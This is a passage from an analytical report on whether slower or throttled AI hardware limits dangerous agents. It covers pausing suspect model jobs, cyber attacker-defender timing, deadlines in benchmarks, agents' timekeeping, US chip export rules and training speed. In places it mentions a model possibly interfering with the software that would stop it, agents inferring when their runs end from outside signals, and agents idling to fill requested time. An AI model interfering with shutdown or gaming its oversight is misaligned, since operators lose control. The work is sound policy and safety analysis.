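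A throttle would add little protection once an operator has decided to stop a model, because stopping it can take less than a minute. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job on the company's research computers. At 100 tokens a second, an agent could write 3,500 more tokens in that time, and a fivefold slowdown would reduce this to 700. But at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, 35 seconds is enough for only one or two actions.

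Unlike throttling, a pause also stops the attack for as long as investigators need. Pausing only one job lets harmless work on the chip continue, which Ma and Forzani wanted their throttle to protect. Their argument for throttling is stronger when the operator is unsure and the job is too important to stop, or when a model might interfere with the software that would stop it. OpenAI says its system stops model output if the system fails, which addresses some of the same danger without new circuits.

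Pausing or throttling a model helps only if the operator of the chips wants to do it. Hugging Face could not have paused or throttled the agents attacking it, because they ran on someone else's computers. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no reason to slow it down.

### When defenders slow down too

A throttle on one suspect agent leaves defenders' computers alone, but a sales restriction or a legal cap on speed may slow down defenders as well as attackers. The timing model shows which side benefits when both slow down by the same factor. If both start at the same moment, then

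defender's lead = s × (attacker's model time − defender's model time) + (attacker's other time − defender's other time)

A larger s helps the side that needs less model time. The next table shows two hypothetical contests.

| Contest | Attacker's model + other time | Defender's model + other time | First to finish at full speed | First to finish after a fivefold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approve each defensive step | 6 + 2 hours | 2 + 10 hours | Attacker (8 hours against 12) | Defender (20 against 32) |
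| Defence is mostly automated | 2 + 5 hours | 5 + 1 hours | Defender (6 against 7) | Attacker (15 against 26) |

In the first contest, the defender spends most of the time waiting for people, so slower hardware lengthens the attack much more than the response. It delays the response more when defenders have automated their work.

Hugging Face relied on AI for defence when its staff used agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. If that hardware had been five times slower, an analysis that needed four hours of model time would have needed 20. That would still have been faster than the usual method, but a live intruder would have had 16 more hours.

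*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews this incident and describes the effect of speed as leaving people less time to respond to automated attacks. It cautions that the account of the incident does not establish a measured advantage for attack or defence, because there is no comparable investigation at human pace and no common way to measure the speed of the two sides.

Kassianik and colleagues provide a partial comparison. Besides the 39 hacking challenges, they had agents search security logs to answer 31 questions about two recorded attacks on a fictional company's network. Agents could spend up to $2.10 per attempt, and the researchers then counted how many successful attempts had cost $0.80 or less.

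| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Attack score at full budget | Defence score at $0.80 | Defence score at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

If spending rises steadily over a run, cutting the budget from $2.10 to $0.80 is like making the model 2.6 times slower under a fixed deadline. Opus 4.8 would then lose 18.8 percentage points in attack and 2.6 in defence. The DeepSeek model would also lose much more in attack than in defence. GPT-5.5 would lose more in defence (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6), mostly because it solved nearly all the hacking challenges cheaply.

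Kassianik and colleagues think extra spending helps attackers because it lets them explore more and gives them more chances to recover from a false start. In the defence task, the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the important evidence. Doubling the DeepSeek model's budget to $4.20 in a separate run raised its defence score by only 0.9 points. If this pattern is typical, a general slowdown would hurt attackers more than defenders.

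But the evidence for that is weak. The logs and questions had been public for years, and the models seem to have remembered some of the answers. Without tools or background information, Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% on the defence questions and GPT-5.5 54.9%. Recalling an answer takes few tokens, so the remembered answers probably make defence look less sensitive to the budget than it is. The defence budget also covered paid web searches and database look-ups, which a slower AI chip would not affect. And the agents were investigating a finished attack, so no intruder was making progress while they worked.

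Cost may matter as much as time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that AI has traditionally helped defenders respond in real time, but that the rising cost of running the best models could favour attackers. Defenders have to protect everything they own, while an attacker needs only one way in. Slower chips would add to that cost, since each token takes more chip time.

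AISI's exercise suggests that many defenders could afford it. One model used less than £150 worth of tokens to find a serious flaw that took five separate steps to exploit, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 worth. Even at five times the price, the total would be under £5,000. Skilled staff were scarcer than money. When models reviewed the source code, they reported many problems that were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. Slower chips would not have made the sorting take longer.

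Defenders can also do this work before an attack. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists finding and repairing weaknesses, detecting threats, and responding to incidents among the promising uses of AI. Defenders can make the repairs over weeks on slow hardware, provided attackers don't find the same weaknesses first. Detection and response are more urgent, so a general slowdown would harm them most.

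Better defences can also do much of what a slowdown does. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled attacks by many AI agents that each try something different, and found that small improvements in the number or quality of defences can make up for much larger growth in attacks. As a simpler illustration, if each layer of defence independently stops 80% of attempts, adding one layer cuts successful attacks to a fifth. A fivefold slowdown would do the same if it left attackers time for a fifth as many attempts. The extra layer would also work against attackers with unlimited time, as long as its chance of stopping each new attempt did not fall.

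### Time limits in tests

Safety tests often have deadlines too. A tester may stop a run after a few hours because the agent might be stuck or because computers are expensive. A model on slower hardware gets less done before the limit, so its score can fall even though its capability without a time limit is unchanged. Under TerminalBench's longest limit of 3.3 hours, an agent that spends all its time on model calls and is slowed fivefold would complete only what it previously did in 40 minutes.

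Technical faults can have a similar effect. When Kassianik and colleagues tested MiniMax M3 on the hacking challenges, 6 of its 117 attempts failed because of problems with the provider's service. In four of them, requests kept timing out until the agent had no retries left. The researchers counted all six as failures because they wanted to measure the whole service that a customer would use. The model scored 76.5% and could have scored up to 5 points more without the faults.

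Testers therefore need to decide which capability they want to measure. A wall-clock limit makes sense for an attack with a deadline, if it is close to the time a real attacker would have. For work done in private, a limit on tokens or money is better because neither depends on chip speed. A tester who uses a short wall-clock limit on slow hardware could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

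In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) let agents work without a time limit on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering coding, office software, research and difficult exam questions. The agents decided when to stop, and the median run took 6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 13 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With inference five times slower, these runs would take at most 30, 50 and 65 minutes, so a limit of several hours would not affect the typical task.

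In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a stated time. They tested three time lengths for each task, and the longest was usually 16 times the shortest. Astra worked about 12 times as long when asked for the longest time as when asked for the shortest, but its score was the same on 64% of tasks and higher on only 23%. A fivefold slowdown under a deadline would probably leave most of these scores unchanged too. But the extra time helped a lot on some tasks. In one office task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

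### Whether agents can manage their own time

A slowed agent could still meet some deadlines if it noticed the time and chose a shorter plan. *AgentTime* shows that models differ greatly in this skill. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used an external timer to measure how closely each model's running time matched the requested time. The typical miss is the average factor by which a run was too long or too short.

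| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Running Fable in Astra's usual software, and Astra in Fable's, changed the results much less than changing the model did.

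An agent that finishes on time has not necessarily used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the activity in 158 of Astra's runs. In 14 of these, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately waited for the remaining time to pass. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

These agents could check a clock, but only between stretches of thinking. When asked to answer one hard question in 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and took 15 minutes to answer. On chips five times slower, the same stretch of thinking would last 50 minutes. An agent like that could miss a deadline before finding out it was running late.

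Astra and Sol were worse at predicting how long a task would take than at keeping to a requested time. Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9 for Astra, 3.8 for Sol and 2.6 for Fable, whose error was slightly smaller than its typical miss on requested times. Most forecasts were too high. On average, Sol predicted about three times its actual running time and Astra about 1.4 times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not vary the speed of the chips, but if the models kept making the same forecasts after a fivefold slowdown, Sol would predict about 60% of the time it needed for tasks that consist almost entirely of model time, and Astra less than 30%. Both would then be likely to choose plans that they could not finish in time.

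Slower agents also have to rely on older information, which is more likely to be out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models look something up again when they should. They built more than 1,800 conversations, in settings from archives to stock markets, and varied how much time passed before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should answer from what it already knew or check again. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model agreed with them more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An intruder with this weakness could keep working on a flaw that the victim had already fixed, and a defender could keep watching an account that the intruder had abandoned. Cheng and colleagues found that telling most models to consider the time helped little, but further training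 could help.

Better timekeeping would also make a throttle less effective. An agent that can compare its progress with a clock can tell that its chips have slowed down and switch to a quicker plan. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to work out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. An agent that knows its deadline can do the most important steps first, so it may lose much less than four-fifths of what it could have achieved at full speed.

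## Slower chips in use: export controls, Chinese models, and one model at several speeds

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, so Chinese developers have spent four years working with slower chips, fewer chips or both. Their experience is the closest thing to a large trial of slower hardware, although the rules kept changing and developers found other sources of computing power. Services that run one model at several speeds allow a cleaner comparison because the model's weights stay the same.

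### What the export rules limited

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for advanced chips bound for China and presumed that the government would deny most applications. The Bureau is part of the US Commerce Department. A chip fell under the rule only if it reached two limits. One was a total speed of 600 gigabytes a second for its links to other chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records. The other was an arithmetic score of 4,800, on a measure that regulators later refined and renamed:

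total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just over the limit. The H100's TPP is about 16,000.

| In force | What the rule covered | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s |
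| November 2023 | Chips with fast arithmetic | TPP of 4,800, or less for densely built chips |
| December 2024 | Stacks of fast memory | 2 GB/s per square millimetre |
| April 2025 | The H20 and chips that match its memory or link speed | The H20's own figures |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing for chips up to the H200's class | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s |
| November 2026 | Chips in data centres that Chinese companies use remotely | 12 million TPP in total |

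The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so slower links were enough to escape it. Nvidia's H800, made for China, was an H100 with slower links. That change hampers training much more than it hampers a single agent. When several chips share Llama-3-70B, each exchange for one new token carries about 16 kilobytes, which takes 0.05 microseconds at 300 gigabytes a second in each direction. Erdil's cost model allows one microsecond for the data to hop between chips, so the link's bandwidth hardly matters here. An exchange covering 4,096 tokens, as in training or prefill, takes over 200 microseconds at the same bandwidth.

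The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dropped the condition on links. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not combine many small chips into a system as powerful as the restricted ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 was not restricted if its density was below 3.2. None of these thresholds applied to memory bandwidth.

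### Why the H20 was good at decoding

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 2,370, but it can read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than the H100. Applying Erdil's formulas for a single chip to a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights gives these times for short texts:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
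| Reading a prompt of 4,096 tokens | 0.07 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| One decoding step, one conversation | 4.8 milliseconds | 4.0 milliseconds |
| One decoding step, 300 conversations | 4.8 milliseconds | 32 milliseconds |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, a larger reduction than the fivefold slowdown in Ma and Forzani's simulation. Yet one agent with a chip to itself would decode slightly faster on an H20 than on an H100. If prefill takes 1.4–9.0% of an agent's model time on an H100, the whole run on an H20 would take from 8% less time to 37% more. An operator serving hundreds of people at once would need nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s.

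Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, also described the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training but suitable for inference. The export rule reduced how many people a chip could serve and how quickly it could train a model, but a single copy of a dangerous model could still run almost as fast as before.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, because advanced models need its capacity and speed. The limit covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that it can apply to memory made outside the United States. The rule made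 it harder for China to build its own fast-decoding processors, but it did not restrict H20s, which arrived with their memory already attached.

That gap closed on April 9, 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported in its results that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and taken a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By late July, according to Fortune (2025), the administration had signalled that it might allow sales again.

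### From slower chips to fewer chips

The next two rules relied more on limiting the number of chips sold. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. Its TPP ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the 2023 limit, and the H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. Exporters must show that their total shipments to China are no more than half of their shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

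A developer that obtains H200s avoids most of the slowdown that earlier rules imposed. The cap on shipments still limits how many models it can train and how many users it can serve.

China had also been getting around US sanctions by renting chips abroad through foreign cloud services. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report, cites a *South China Morning Post* estimate that this access is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027. These forecasts predate the rule of November 19, 2026, which is meant to stop companies from using remote access to evade the limits on shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

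The new rule requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that services already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. An H100 provides 16,000 TPP, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. By Erdil's simplified formula, 26 H100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model at its top speed, so a customer below the threshold could run up to 28 copies at that speed. The rule therefore does little to slow one dangerous agent and mainly affects large training runs and services with many users.

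All of these limits are hard to enforce. Ansari points out that export controls rely on regulators to detect chips diverted through third countries and to stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but provide no technical means of doing either.

### Chinese computing power in late 2026

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI the computing power of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electrical power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

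Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, partly because its chips are faster and partly because it has more of them. A 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 2.5 times. If Colossus 2 contained only B200s and B300s, it would have about four times as many chips as Horinger, each about 3.5 times as fast. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia because it makes fewer chips and they are slower.

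A 3.5-fold difference per chip is smaller than a fivefold slowdown, and Horinger has more than enough chips to run a single agent. Huawei's Ascend chips are also good enough for commercial inference. The company's cloud business began offering DeepSeek models on them in February 2025. This shows that the chips have useful throughput, but not how quickly each customer gets an answer or how many chips Huawei needs to provide the service.

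### Why the gap between models says little about inference speed

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones are rough. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, depicts the US lead growing from 3–6 months to 9 months, but this is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement. Individual tests also show a gap. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored well below GPT-6 Astra on *AnalogLayoutWorld* despite using more tokens, and its predecessor GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

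Slow inference in China cannot explain either result. Both models have open weights, so testers elsewhere can run them on whatever chips they like. Both tests also tracked the number of tokens, which does not depend on the chip's speed. The differences must come from the models, including how their developers trained them, or from the software around them.

Training depends on the total computing power available over several months. Having slow chips or too few chips reduces that total, but a developer can largely make up for slow chips by using more of them. Skilled engineering can also get more out of the same chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and the model's compressed key-value cache greatly reduces how much data the chip must read for each new token. Differences in engineering can therefore hide the effects of poor hardware or be mistaken for them.

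Chinese developers also had help from abroad. Parekh lists smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of leading American models. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can transfer some of its abilities with much less computation than the original developer needed. Even if Chinese models had stayed close to American ones, that would not have proved that slow chips have no effect on capabilities, because developers did some of the work on fast chips.

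In November 2026, according to Parekh, the US government and American AI companies acted against all three sources at once. A wider gap over the following year would be better evidence that hardware matters, but the loss of distillation could have contributed to it as well as the loss of chips.

### How slow inference holds back later models

Inference speed affects what later models can do because inference has become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, using the same prefill and decoding as when it answers a customer. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then generates the next round of attempts.

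If generation takes a share g of each round and slows by a factor of s, while everything else keeps its speed, then

slowdown of training = s × g + (1 − g)

| Share of time spent on generation | Slowdown of training when generation is five times slower | Rounds completed in the time that 100 took before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 times | 33 |
| 70% | 3.8 times | 26 |
| 90% | 4.6 times | 22 |

The share tends to be high when attempts contain long reasoning, because the model writes tens of thousands of tokens for each, but the training software can process a finished attempt all at once.

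A developer with a fixed release date would therefore stop training much earlier. The resulting model has different weights, and unlimited time to answer may not make up for the missing training. Its capability without a time limit is lower, whereas slowing a finished model never reduces that capability. The developer can still produce the fully trained model later by training for three to five times as long.

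Extra chips can recover much of this time by running attempts at different problems in parallel, but each round still takes at least as long as its longest attempt. If that attempt is 100,000 tokens long, it takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second, so 1,000 rounds need at least 23 days of generation. At 10 tokens a second, they need at least 116 days, however many chips the developer has. Developers can shorten the wait by updating the weights before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

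The kind of slowdown also matters in reinforcement learning. The H20 is poor at updating weights, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it generates long attempts well in small batches. A developer could use H20s to generate attempts and faster chips to update the weights. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, limiting only arithmetic becomes less effective, and memory bandwidth matters for training as well as for serving users.

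None of this affects a model that already exists, because someone with a copy of its weights can run it on slow chips without repeating the training. Limits on hardware can therefore hold back the next dangerous model more than the current one, provided they cover the clusters that developers train on. Throttling one suspect agent would not hold back the next model unless that agent was doing the research or generating the training data.

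### One model at several speeds

Commercial services come closer to a controlled comparison. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that some providers now sell a single model in more than one speed mode. In the paper's example, writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on an A100, 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card with rounded weights. At those speeds, a task that needs 200,000 tokens would take 67 minutes on the A100 and 5.6 hours on the consumer card.

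Providers can change a model's speed without changing its weights. To make it faster, they can put fewer customers in each batch, spread the model over more chips or use speculative decoding. Using smaller batches is expensive because it reduces total throughput. On the Vera Rubin rack described earlier, raising each user's speed fivefold cut total output by a factor of about 61, so each token took about 61 times as much machine time and, if priced by machine time, would cost about 61 times as much. Smaller increases in speed cost much less, and a fast mode makes commercial sense only for those.

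Specialised chips such as Groq's reach high speeds by keeping the model's weights in memory on the processor itself. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which has 44 gigabytes of this memory. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each, enough to fill more than three wafers. Usami and colleagues measured the speed of their Groq rack but not the quality of its answers. There is no reason to expect the quality to differ if the arithmetic and settings are equivalent.

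A model also can't detect how fast it is running, because its input is text, and a slower chip doesn't change that text unless it includes the time. Garikaparthi had four models estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long, and the older GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The estimates from two small open models, running on A100s, had no clear relation to the actual times. When asked afterwards how long an answer had taken, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took about 8.

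These results fit the view that a slower chip doesn't change a model's behaviour. GPT-5 would presumably make the same time estimates on hardware five times slower, where they would be only about 1.2 times too long. But if an agent checks a clock and switches to a shorter plan, its answers could get worse on slow hardware, even with the same weights and no deadline cutting it off.

### When rounding changes the score

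Two services can also differ in numerical precision, which is easy to mistake for an effect of speed. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can matter. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, whole numbers between 256 and 512 are stored only in steps of two:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real differences are much smaller. But the order in which numbers are added can vary between chips, and even between batch sizes on the same chip. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. The new answer is about as likely to be better as worse, so this kind of rounding makes individual answers vary without lowering the average score.

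Rounding the weights themselves to fewer bits can make a model systematically worse. Going from 16 bits to 4 means the chip reads a quarter as many bytes for each token, which can make decoding for a single user almost four times as fast. That gives both providers and owners of slow chips a reason to round. In Garikaparthi's example, the consumer card is slower than the A100 and also runs more heavily rounded weights. If a model scores lower on that card, the rounding lowered the score, even if the owner rounded the weights because the memory was slow.

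Rounding often does little damage. The 8-bit models that Kang and colleagues used in their trading and fighting games lost little quality and gained enough speed to win more often. But small errors can add up over a long run. Suppose an agent has to take 1,000 steps without a fatal mistake, and rounding raises the chance of such a mistake from 0.10% to 0.12% per step. The agent's chance of finishing falls from 37% to 30%, although a test of single steps would hardly detect the change.

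Benchmarks need to be large to reveal such differences between providers. If a model succeeds on about 70% of n independent tasks, the random error in the difference between two services' scores is

standard error = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

With 200 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a real difference of 2 points would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 4,200 tasks, or fewer if both services attempt the same tasks and the tester compares their results task by task. A fair test of speed would also keep the precision, the token budget and the software around the model the same, and let the slower service run until it finished.
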